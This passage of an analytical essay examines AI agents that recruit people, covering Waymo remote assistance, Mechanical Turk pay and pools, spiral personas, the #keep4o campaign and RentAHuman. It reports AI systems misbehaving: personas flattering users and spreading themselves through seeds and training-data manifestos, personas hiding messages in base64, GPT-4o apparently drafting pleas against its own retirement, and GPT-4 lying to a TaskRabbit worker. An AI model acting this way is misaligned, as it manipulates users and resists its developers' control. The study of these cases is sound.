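Much of the burden falls on bystanders. An agent with access to your email can work out, without your contacts' consent, which of them know what, which reply fastest and which tend to say yes. The most helpful ones will get the most questions. An attacker who breaks into the agent gets the same information and can pose as you to ask a colleague to approve a document. Bhatt also expects people to give worse answers when they get too many requests. A content moderator with a long queue of flagged posts may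 start approving them unread, and the agent will trust her approvals.

Several of these cases are hypothetical, including the patient and the mother with the Social Security number, and Bhatt gives no figures on how common such requests are. In some cases, the arrangement is also convenient for the person recruited. The patient had to go into the scanner herself, and the agent spared her most of the phone calls. A driver who photographs a dented car for an insurer's agent wants the claim paid. In another of Bhatt's examples, an agent asks a nurse whether a consultant can take one more complex case. The argument is much stronger for the nurse and the restaurant staff, because they do the work while somebody else benefits.

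Bhatt wants agents to log every request they make to a person, including whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer. He also wants auditors to be able to inspect the logs. Waymo's case suggests that keeping logs is easier than opening them to outsiders. The company already records every exchange between an assistant and a car, but the public doesn't know how many there are.

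He would also cap the number of requests an agent can make per hour, as software companies already do for ordinary APIs. But a cap on each agent doesn't limit how many requests one person receives. If 30 colleagues each have an agent that may make two requests an hour, a helpful nurse could still get 60 an hour. It would be better to cap what each person receives, with some allowance for emergencies. According to a company statement that Gioino quotes, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. A strict cap might have kept more of them waiting.

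Bhatt proposes that people should be told when an agent has profiled them, and should be able to see what it inferred, correct it and opt out. European data protection law already requires notice when an organisation obtains personal data indirectly, but he finds no law that covers a bystander whom someone else's agent has quietly profiled. Notices could become a nuisance, since an agent with ten years of email might have to write to thousands of people. For people paid to do this work, he wants a minimum rate, a right to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks, and a rule that they must be told when an AI agent is directing them.

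Bhatt would keep developers accountable, especially when their agent asks for a confirmation in order to shift responsibility. A developer who stays liable benefits from a confirmation only if it catches mistakes. However, it is hard to prove why the agent asked. A shopper who reads the basket carefully and still buys the wrong thing also seems to deserve some of the blame, whatever the law eventually decides.

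### Which gaps better machines will close

One way to sort the five functions is to ask whether anybody would still insist on a person if a machine could do the job perfectly. Nobody would insist on a person to close a car door. The obstacle there is purely technical, and Waymo is already removing it. The companies told Euronews (2026) that they expected future cars to have automated doors. In May 2026, Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the first public rides in a purpose-built car with "elevator-like doors", which presumably shut themselves. Cleaning is harder to automate. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker that August about what passengers leave on the back seat.

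Difficulty reading street scenes is also a technical gap, and the helpers' answers can help close it. Motional, another of the companies that replied to Markey, wrote that the paths its assistants review can become training data meant to reduce the need for assistance. Progress is uneven. In December 2025, amid a federal inquiry into illegal passing of school buses, Waymo told regulators it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software. The Austin incident came a month later. By August 2026 Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities, where its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If requests per mile halve while mileage doubles, the assistants still handle the same number of requests.

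Bhatt thinks agents' need for information will grow faster than sensors and robots can meet it. He doesn't support this claim, and Waymo's falling rate of requests counts against it, at least for driving. But some observation gaps will remain because of cost. A camera outside every shop would give the courier company the information it needs, but occasionally paying a passer-by $10 is cheaper.

The need for expert judgement should shrink as models improve in fields where results can be checked, such as code. But when "good" means that a client or an audience will accept the work, somebody has to find out what they accept, and a model that grades itself by its own taste has no outside check. Models can learn taste from people, but tastes vary and change, and recruiters keep seeking experts in new fields, including "North American early to mid-teen humor" in one advertisement.

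A better model doesn't remove the need for a human licence holder, signatory or witness, because the law or other people require one. People are also needed to bear liability as long as a model has no money of its own to pay damages. According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three driverless cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

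China has since loosened its rule. Only regulators can close gaps of this kind, and they can also open new ones. Markey's office argues that remote assistants should generally hold a US driver's licence. If Congress required this, Waymo's staff in the Philippines would have to get one or stop advising cars in the US, however good their answers were.

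## Why people take part, and how voluntary it is

A system that needs a person has to give that person a reason to help, usually money. People also help because a task is fun or serves a cause, or because it comes with something else they want to do. Since 2025, some people have worked for chatbots out of attachment to them, posting the chatbots' messages, building websites for them and campaigning to keep them running.

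### Pay

Some tasks on Mechanical Turk paid as little as one cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, even though workers' ability to switch requesters with a click seemed likely to make underpaying them hard.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues measured how much power the requesters had in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020). They analysed a large set of tasks scraped from the site, using machine learning to control for other differences between well-paid and badly paid tasks. They also reanalysed five experiments that had set pay at random. Both methods gave a labour supply elasticity of about 0.1, which means that a requester who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of the workforce (VoxEU, *Monopsony in online labour markets*).

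A textbook calculation shows how low pay could go. Suppose each completed task is worth *v* to a requester who pays *w*, and that the elasticity is *e*. Raising the pay attracts more workers, but the requester also has to pay more to everyone who would have come anyway. Profit is highest when

*w* = *v* × *e* / (1 + *e*).

With an elasticity of 0.1, the best wage for the requester is about 9 cents for each dollar the work is worth. With an elasticity of 10, it would be about 91 cents. Real requesters may pay more than the formula gives, out of decency or because they are in a hurry.

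Mechanical Turk has closed, and experts who train AI models are paid far more than its workers were. Yet the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance differs more than tenfold between platforms. The platforms may require different skills, but if they don't, a gap this wide suggests that many people can't easily move to one that pays better.

### Play, public spirit and by-products

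Thousands of people played the ESP Game for points alone, without needing to care what their labels were for. In Galaxy Zoo, an astronomy project that began in 2007, volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. The task is not very game-like, and much of its appeal is helping with real research. Organizers who rely on public spirit therefore have a good reason to tell people what their work is for.

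People need little or no persuasion when a system collects a by-product of something they are already doing. Many reCAPTCHA users probably did not know they were transcribing old newspapers. The restaurant employees who answered an agent's questions about ingredients were just doing their jobs.

### Lopez's study of spiral personas

A persona is a character that a language model plays in conversation, often with a name and a story about itself. In the spring of 2025, many ChatGPT users began reporting that a persona had "awakened" and was conscious. Most were probably talking to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

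Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, tried to find out what such personas were getting their users to do. She went through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand to avoid giving an AI the chance to sabotage the research. The personas kept returning to spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, so she called them spiral personas.

Lopez's typical case starts in April 2025 with the "awakening" of an AI persona. Sometimes the user has pasted in a "seed", a prompt somebody wrote to bring out such a persona. In May the user posts a short introduction on Reddit, followed by a long manifesto in the persona's voice. User and persona now call themselves a "dyad", and posts about the user's earlier interests taper off. A project follows in June. By July the AI writes almost everything posted from the account, and users paste messages back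 and forth so their personas can talk to each other. In August many users begin to recover. Lopez says the timing varied a lot and that she put the stages in this order partly to tell the story.

The projects took real effort. Users tested and spread seeds. They put together "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restart it later, perhaps on another company's model. They set up websites, subreddits and Discord servers, and campaigned for AI rights. They also published manifestos, many meant for the training data of future models. This might work. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition and described it in two obviously bogus papers, after which chatbots presented it to users as real. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), Lopez estimated that about 30% of cases involved a project.

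One user joked that people like them had become "copy and paste bots". In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols, and their users kept passing along messages they presumably could not read. Those users easily met the three conditions for being a component. They received a block of text, they delivered it without needing to understand it, and anyone with a Reddit account could have done the same. But nobody had hired them, and it isn't clear that the system had a principal.

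The study has serious limits. Lopez saw only public posts, so she would have missed anyone who kept a persona private. She gives the total only as "hundreds if not thousands", which makes the 30% figure hard to use. She names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no control group, and some of these may be common among Reddit users. Others can easily check her finding that about half of the few seeds she tried produced the right sort of persona, even on GPT-5.

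Private conversations give a closer view of how attachment develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After either side expressed romantic interest or friendship, conversations tended to go on much longer. Perhaps the affection kept people talking, or perhaps people who already intended to talk for longer were more affectionate. The study left out logs that showed no delusions, so its percentages don't describe ordinary users.

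### What a persona intends and what makes it spread

Lopez compares the relationship to symbiosis and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. She thinks most of her cases were parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced false beliefs, although some users seemed fine and at least one persona may have prevented a suicide. She thinks the harmful pattern most likely emerged without anyone planning it, through personas that were mostly not malicious.

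One way to make this precise, borrowed from parasitology, is to ask what is being copied. On this approach, the parasite is the pattern of text and behaviour that gets people to post seeds and manifestos, and the persona is more like a symptom. The pattern can spread at the user's expense even when the persona expresses only goodwill, because texts that move people to copy them become more common whether or not they are sincere. For example, many spiral personas describe an "Ache" at losing their memory when a chat ends, and such a plea would help the pattern spread even if the personas felt nothing.

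An experiment with AI agents gives this some support. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief to spread, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. They evolved the prompts over several generations, keeping those that spread best. Talk of consciousness, resonance, mirrors and echoes kept appearing, largely regardless of the belief. So when a persona talks this way, its language may reflect what spreads among language models rather than what the persona wants. However, an AI model wrote the prompts after being told they were supposed to spread, so the language may only reflect that model's associations with contagious ideas. The experiment also involved no human users.

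The main explanation may be training rather than spreading. A model trained partly on users' approval could learn that certain people like flattering mysticism, and produce it anew for each of them. Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, and about half the accounts she tracked have stopped posting this material since OpenAI first removed that model in August 2025. A pattern that spread well by itself should have depended less on one product. The timing doesn't fit exactly, though, because paying users had GPT-4o back within days.

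A reader who replied to Lopez said this account left out what the users believed. If they thought they were helping conscious beings in trouble, posting strange text on Reddit was natural, and "misguided altruism" would be a better description than parasitism. The reader compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that treats it as an infectious style of writing and never mentions that Christians think it is true. Some of the users could also be making art, since they posted many poems and pictures. The same reader found the texts "intensely, repulsively boring" and doubted that they had much appeal as literature.

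The objection is good, because the texts don't show why anyone copied them. Lopez accepted that altruism and curiosity motivated many users, but she thought the personas had also given them an inflated sense of importance. It is hard to tell from public posts alone whether a persona created that feeling or the user already had it.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

The largest effort on behalf of a chatbot was the #keep4o campaign, which had little to do with spirals. It began after OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and renewed protests failed to change the decision.

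The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) followed the campaign into October 2026, when the main petition had 23,930 signatures. In another petition, campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure, pointing out that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users could not select GPT-4o. In late February, about thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. The campaigners first demanded the model back. Later they asked only that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least promise not to delete them.

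It is unclear whether GPT-4o recruited these people. Lopez came to suspect that its success in August was more than luck. She quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who described getting many private messages pleading for GPT-4o that GPT-4o had clearly written. Roon was not neutral, having also posted "I hope it dies soon" about the model, and someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint may just want help with the writing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's broader warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can influence its users until they oppose its retirement.

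The campaigners gave many reasons for keeping the model. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts. Of these posts, 22,879 gave a clear reason, and a post could be counted under two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
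| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In only 12% did they raise rights or welfare, a category that combines the interests of people and AI. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts, and has so far reported checks on only 200 of them.

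For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) had two people read all 1,482 English posts gathered from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment and 13% described dependence on the model for work. One user, who had named the persona Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", but 52% of them discussed rights, compared with 15% of posts that barely mentioned a loss of choice.

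Neither study could identify posts that GPT-4o wrote for its users, because they would look like any other post. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition ChatGPT users started in November 2026 to save an old voice mode, offers a slightly helpful comparison. Its arguments are mostly about practicality and accessibility, and it shows that people do campaign for products they like without any persona asking them to. But the petition also lists the character of each voice, including one it calls "Composed and direct".

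Most of the #keep4o campaigners seem to have acted for themselves. They chose their own slogans and tactics, so they don't meet the conditions for being components either. GPT-4o still contributed to the campaign by making people fond of it and helping some of them write their letters. Proving that it recruited them in a stronger sense would require chat logs in which the model brought up the campaign first. It seems quite plausible that this happened in some of Lopez's dyads.

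### What makes taking part voluntary

A person takes part voluntarily if they know who is asking and what for, have a tolerable alternative, and can stop.

A reasonable standard is that the passer-by should know whatever would change her answer. She doesn't need to see the courier company's route plan, but if she would refuse to photograph the shop for a burglar, she needs some assurance about who wants the picture. Many arrangements fall short of this standard. Katya, who wrote marking schemes for an AI model, never learned whose model it was. People have applied for jobs without being told that the manager was an AI, and some helpers did not know they were assisting a crime.

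Some users work for a persona because they believe it suffers. If that belief is false, they resemble people who donate to a charity that doesn't exist, in that nobody pressured them but they didn't get what they thought they were choosing. Nobody can be certain the belief is false, though, and Lopez takes the possibility that personas suffer seriously enough to archive them herself.

Warning people may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. Telling the simulated user about this tendency reduced the risk of sliding into false belief but did not eliminate it. In the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, by contrast, a short warning made AI agents almost immune to the spreading ideas. Neither result comes from real people.

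The philosopher Serena Olsaretti makes the condition about alternatives precise by saying that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it *because* they have no acceptable alternative. A person who has nowhere else to go but would have stayed anyway is therefore staying voluntarily. This makes the elasticity of 0.1 hard to interpret, because it doesn't show why Mechanical Turk workers put up with a pay cut. Some may have enjoyed the tasks or been filling time, while others may have needed the money and had no better way to earn it.

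People who type distorted words to use a website can stop only by giving up the site, which is a small loss for a blog and a large one for a benefits office. Users can close the window on a persona at any time, but those who believe that this hurts someone will find it hard. Lopez's archive may help, because she invites people who want to leave an unhealthy relationship with a persona to send her its details, so that they need not feel they are abandoning it. Other users left when the AI told a lie too blatant to ignore. One user believed for six months that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged the persona's claims.

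Lopez holds that consent doesn't affect whether a persona is a parasite. She imagines an ant infected with cordyceps, a fungus that takes over its host's behaviour. The ant might feel happy and eager to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. The obvious reply is that adults may choose odd projects. People spend years on model railways, or on religions their neighbours think are false, and we don't usually describe them as hosts to parasites.

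Both can be right, because they answer different questions. People consent to harmful things such as smoking, so Lopez is right that consent can't settle whether a relationship is parasitic. But it matters a great deal in deciding whether anyone else should step in. The ant is also a poor model of the user, because a persona, unlike a fungus, makes claims that a person can doubt, check or discuss with a friend. The comparison fits better when the user stops seeing friends and asks only the chatbot whether it is telling the truth.

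### When a free choice is still unfair

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one side of a deal can take unfair advantage of the other even when both enter it voluntarily and both gain. He called this mutually advantageous exploitation.

In the courier example, the photograph was worth up to $25 to the company, which paid $10 for it. If the passer-by's time and trouble are worth $3, she gains $7 and the company gains $15. Now suppose the agent has learned from her earlier jobs that she accepts almost anything above $3, so it offers her $4. She knows what the picture is for, has other things to do, and can walk away. She accepts and gains $1, while the company gains $21.

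Wertheimer considers a price fair if it is roughly what the two sides would have agreed on in a competitive market. If other people nearby would get $10 for the same picture, then $4 is unfair. The requester who pays 9 cents for a dollar's worth of work also pays unfairly by this test, because competition would push the wage up towards the dollar. The test is less helpful when very many poor people compete for the same tasks, since the competitive price may be tiny as well. Some philosophers would add that fair pay has to cover a person's basic needs.

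Wertheimer took seriously the question of how offering the passer-by $4 could be worse than ignoring her, since ignoring her would leave her with nothing and yet the company would do nothing wrong. One answer is that once the company deals with her, it has to deal with her fairly. But that doesn't mean the law should forbid the $4 job, because a ban could leave her with no job at all. Here the company would pay up to $25, so a minimum of $10 would give her another $6 and the photograph would still get taken, while a minimum of $30 would end the job.

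Market prices are little help in judging attachment, since there is no going rate for writing a persona's manifesto. How the attachment came about matters more. If a company trained a chatbot to claim feelings because lonely people would then keep paying, it would be profiting from a belief it had no good reason to encourage. The evidence about GPT-4o doesn't show that OpenAI did this on purpose, and in April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering.

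The passer-by can always turn down the $4, but refusing will raise the price only if the next person with a phone refuses too.

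## How the system keeps working when one person leaves

If the passer-by turns down the $4, the courier company's agent loses very little. It sends the same message to the next person with a phone, who needs no training.

Her slot is easy to refill for several reasons. The instructions are written down, and the agent's files hold the route, the list of shops and the results so far, so nobody has to remember them. The task takes minutes, and little is lost if someone gives up halfway. The agent can risk using a stranger because it can check a photograph quickly. The street also has plenty of other people on it, which gives the system redundancy, meaning that more people can fill the slot than it needs at one time.

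A driver may be much harder to replace. If she has memorised the door codes of sixty apartment blocks and never written them down, a replacement with the same licence and van will have to ring doorbells to get in for the first week.

Mechanical Turk specialised in tasks that almost anyone could do. In *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) describe a survey they posted there every 15 minutes from March 2015. Each copy was for one worker, took about 30 seconds and paid 5 cents. Nobody could answer more than once in 30 days, so filling every copy required nearly 2,900 different people a month. By the end of July 2017, the survey had 84,511 responses from 39,461 people, or about one response for every 15 minutes.

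A system that can cope with losing one random helper may still break down when it loses a key person, who does an unusually large share of the work or knows something nobody else does. It may also break down when it loses many people at once.

### The arithmetic of asking the next person

Suppose each person the agent asks accepts with probability *a*, and that their answers don't affect one another. All *n* people decline with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one accepts is

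1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

If each request has a 5% chance of success (*a* = 5%), a single request will probably fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with 20 requests and 99% with 90. If one of those 90 people deletes the app, the chance falls from 99.01% to 98.96%.

If half the pool refuses on principle and the agent can't tell which half, the acceptance rate falls to 2.5%, and the agent needs about 182 requests to get back to a 99% chance of success. If it still sends only 90, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The company has to send more messages and perhaps wait longer, but it can still get the photographs.

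The delay depends on how the agent asks. If it asks people one by one and gives each half a minute, the average wait rises from ten minutes to twenty, which is all the time allowed for the shop photograph. Asking all 182 at once avoids the wait, but four or five people will accept on average, and the agent has to turn most of them away or pay for pictures it doesn't need. It can also record who always says no and stop asking them, which brings the acceptance rate back up to 5% as long as enough willing people remain.

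### Danish volunteers and cardiac arrests

A phone app in Denmark is a good test of the formula. When an emergency dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest, the app alerts the nearest 20 registered volunteers within 1.8 kilometres. Those who accept get directions to the patient or to a defibrillator on the way.

Nielsen, Folke and colleagues (2022), in *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,877 of these cases from 2018 to 2020. Earlier research on the programme had found that 25–30% of alerted volunteers accept. At 25%, the formula gives a 99.7% chance that at least one of 20 will accept. Nobody accepted in 152 of the cases, compared with about six expected at that rate.

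The failures were not spread evenly:

| Where or when | Cases | Nobody accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Densely populated areas | 689 | 3.2% |
| Intermediate areas | 612 | 9.2% |
| Thinly populated areas | 575 | 12.9% |
| 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 882 | 6.1% |
| 4 p.m. to midnight | 639 | 5.8% |
| Midnight to 8 a.m. | 356 | 17.1% |

In the countryside, the app often couldn't find 20 people to alert. In thinly populated areas, the median number of volunteers alerted was one when nobody accepted and 12 when somebody did. The formula accounts for this well enough, since one person with a 25% acceptance rate usually won't accept.

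Night is a bigger problem. Volunteers presumably sleep at similar hours, so the acceptance rate drops for all of them at once and their answers are no longer independent. Even in densely populated areas, where the app usually reached 20 people, the failure rate was about ten times the predicted rate. The study doesn't break those cases down by hour, so it's unclear how much of the gap sleep explains. It also left out cases with no volunteer in range, which makes the coverage look better than it was.

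When few people accept an alert, many of the others may have missed it rather than refused. In Denmark, about half of those alerted respond, and roughly half of those accept. *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders*, a paper on choosing whom to alert, cites a survey in which 32% of responders had not received the notification, mostly because they were away from their phones. A dead phone battery loses the system a helper just as a refusal does, but it is much easier to fix.

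Volunteers who accept an alarm don't always arrive before the ambulance. In cases where volunteers answered a follow-up question about this, at least one arrived first 65% of the time. If those cases were typical, a volunteer got there first in about 60% of all the alarms. That is still a good result for unpaid strangers, and other programmes have done much worse. Nielsen and colleagues cite a British app that got an acceptance in only 16% of cases in London and 15% in the East Midlands.

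### Counting Mechanical Turk's workers

A paid marketplace should be able to keep a large pool of workers more easily. But the size of Mechanical Turk's pool was in dispute for years, because many of the 500,000 people who had signed up had presumably stopped logging in.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, applied a method that ecologists use to count fish. You catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. If the two catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish, and *m* fish appear in both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

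"The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers" applied capture-recapture, a method used to estimate fish populations, to the worker records of seven research laboratories. The records covered 33,408 people between 2012 and 2015, and the analysis allowed for arrivals and departures. The paper estimated that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months. About 26% of these left each quarter and a similar number arrived, so half the pool turned over in seven months while its size stayed about the same.

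Higher pay didn't enlarge the pool. The best-paid quarter of tasks drew on an estimated 6,200 workers, and the worst-paid quarter on 8,400. The estimated pool was larger for tasks posted in larger batches, rising from 3,400 workers for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the most active workers took new tasks before anyone else saw them.

If so, this is a problem for the counting method, which in its simple form assumes that every worker is equally likely to appear in a sample. Imagine a pool of 20,000 workers in which 2,000 regulars each have a 50% chance of appearing in any sample, and the other 18,000 each have a 5% chance. Each sample contains about 1,900 people, and about 545 appear in both, nearly all of them regulars. The formula gives about 6,600 workers, about a third of the true number.

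Difallah and colleagues raised this objection and adjusted their own estimate for it. A simple calculation from two months of their survey gave 13,410 workers. When they accounted for some workers being more likely to respond than others, the estimate rose to about 178,800. Only about 2,450 of these were available at any given moment.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they count different groups. The 7,300 are people who would take one laboratory's experiments in one quarter, while the 178,800 are people available at some point in 28 months. The larger figure also depends heavily on an assumed curve, because the study estimates that 78% of those people never answered its survey. But direct records support a large total. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) found 250,810 different workers who had completed at least one task through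 TurkPrime, a service that helped researchers run studies on the site.

For a requester who needs an answer within the hour, the 2,450 matter most. That number is still 27 times the 90 requests in the example. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half the workers left within about 400 days, but according to Robinson and colleagues, more than half the American workers in any year were new, and the yearly total stayed at around 80,000 to 85,000.

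However, the most active 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of the tasks in TurkPrime's records, while the least experienced 72.4% completed only 12.3%. If the busiest 5.7% had quit on the same day, requesters would have had to find new people for about 42% of the work, compared with about 5.7% if the same number of workers had quit at random.

For research surveys, at least, entry requirements had made these regulars harder to replace than necessary. Researchers commonly accepted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating, which shut out the roughly 35% who had done fewer than 100. Robinson and colleagues recruited inexperienced workers and concluded that researchers could do so without losing data quality.

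### Losing everyone on the same day

Mechanical Turk could replace nearly any of its workers, but it depended on Amazon to operate. The platform's closure is an example of a common-cause failure, an event that removes many supposedly independent people at once. Strikes, legal bans and network outages can do the same.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an event has emptied the pool when the agent needs somebody. The chance of finding a person is then

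0.9 × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*).

With an acceptance rate of 5%, 90 requests now succeed 89.1% of the time. Doubling the number to 180 raises this to just under 90%, and sending more requests can't raise it above 90%. Majority voting is limited in the same way when the voters copy their answers from one AI model.

To get past 90%, the system needs another route to people that the same event won't close. If a second marketplace also has a 10% chance of being down, and the two fail independently, both will be down only 1% of the time. But it is hard to make sure they are independent. Two marketplaces that pay people through the same bank, or reach them over the same phone network, may well go down together.

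Some of Mechanical Turk's customers had this problem. CloudResearch sold researchers a toolkit for running studies on the site. The toolkit was retired on the day the marketplace closed, according to CloudResearch's *Connect*, a page advertising the replacement. Newcomers could not turn to Amazon's own labelling and review services either, because these stopped taking new customers on the same day as Mechanical Turk, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

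In late August, Amazon gave a final 35 days' notice that no workers would be available on Mechanical Turk from October 1. It posted the notice as a banner at the top of the homepage, where it still offered "a global, on-demand, 24x7 workforce". Kauffman, who had helped to organise the site's workers, writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon sent a bulk email two days after the first headlines. Krista Pawloski, another organiser, said that insurance and travel companies were rushing to find other suppliers, according to The Next Web.

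Whether the system survived depends on what you count as part of it. The marketplace did not survive, but the larger business of supplying human judgements to AI developers continued through Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, which had already attracted many of the workers. An insurer that needed labelled data had a difficult month and had to rewrite some software. A developer that was already buying from two suppliers may have been barely affected.

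Workers had less protection than requesters. Kauffman had depended on the site for full-time work after an illness forced her to work from home. Requesters could manage without her because thousands of other people could do the same tasks, but that didn't help her if she could no longer use the site. Workers can reduce this risk by joining several platforms, though each may require them to pass its own tests and build a new record of approved work.

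A common cause can also overwhelm people without removing any of them, as the San Francisco power cut did to Waymo's remote assistants. Twice as many assistants might have cleared the backlog, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

### People who are expensive to replace

Losing one person matters more when a task requires a scarce skill, because fewer people can do it. Suppose the courier company needs a customs broker for an urgent parcel, and only four in the city can handle that type of goods. If each is free half the time, the agent has a 94% chance of finding one available. If one of the four retires, the chance falls to 87.5% and the failure rate doubles. Losing one of the 90 passers-by made almost no difference, even though each had only a 5% chance of accepting.

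The formula also counts the job as done once somebody accepts it. That is reasonable for a photograph. But many jobs depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and have never written down, so a new driver can accept the route at once and still be slow for weeks.

Replacing a home health aide, nurse assistant or similar worker who left a job in Iowa cost $4,026 in 2013, according to an analysis cited by Equitable Growth (2020), an American research organisation. This includes recruitment, training and overtime for colleagues while the post was empty. It is almost as much as the total pay for all 84,511 answers to the Mechanical Turk survey.

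More senior people tend to cost more to replace. A 2000 survey of American supermarkets, which Equitable Growth also summarises, put the cost at 46.8% of a year's pay for a store manager and about 22% or more for a department manager. These figures are rough because they include losses that are hard to measure, such as customers who leave because the service gets worse.

Kuhn and Yu (2021) found smaller costs in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, which used daily sales figures from small retail teams whose members had to give notice before quitting. A 10% rise in turnover cost the employer about as much as a 0.6% wage increase. Some of the cost came before the person left, because morale fell after the announcement and colleagues spent time helping to recruit. But only a quarter of departures left a team short-staffed. Kuhn and Yu credit the company's personnel policies for this, so the cost was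 low partly because the company had prepared for departures.

A little turnover may even help. *Labour Turnover and Labour Productivity in a Retail Organization* (2006) reports on 347 shops of a British clothing chain. Productivity was highest when about 20% of staff left and were replaced each year, and was 2.5% higher then than with no turnover. Perhaps some of the leavers were badly suited to the job. Productivity fell as turnover rose above 20%.

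Workers may quit because the business is already in trouble, which makes it hard to tell what their leaving caused. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) avoids this problem by studying 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. After a death, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. An employer that could hire an equally good outsider at the going wage would have had no reason to pay them more. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the person who died, as one would expect if only they could take over the work. The estimated costs of replacing an established worker were large.

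In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining found from the same data that when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, colleagues in *other* occupations earned less afterwards. Their work had probably become less valuable without the specialist, much as nurses in an operating theatre can do less without a surgeon. Replacement costs were also higher where few people in the local labour market did the same job.

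These studies all follow employees, who stay for months or years and learn about one workplace. The findings barely apply to someone doing a two-minute errand, but they do apply to the Waymo assistant with a certificate for difficult requests, or to the nurse whom every agent in the hospital has learned to ask. The courier company could make its driver easier to replace by having the agent ask for each door code as she uses it and save the answer, though she may withhold some codes if she guesses the purpose.

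## AI agents that hire and manage people: what has been measured

Before 2026, the evidence that AI models could recruit people came mostly from demonstrations. In a 2023 safety test before the release of GPT-4, the model got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block software, by claiming to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated TaskRabbit for the model. In June 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, tried to gather 100 people to hear a story the agents had written. Twenty-three came to a park in San Francisco, and a volunteer hosted the event because the agents could not be there.

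In 2026, a marketplace opened for AI agents to hire people, and a start-up put two agents in charge of businesses with paid staff. Outside researchers have counted the tasks that the marketplace's users ask people to do. Most of what is known about the two businesses comes from the start-up itself.

### RentAHuman's first two weeks

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. For their paper *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded all 303 of the site's public listings on February 20. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of the listings paid less than $10.

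The site gives each poster an ID that depends on how they connected, so the IDs show which channel each listing came through.

| Channel | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% |
| API | 52 | 17.2% |
| Connection for AI models | 47 | 15.5% |

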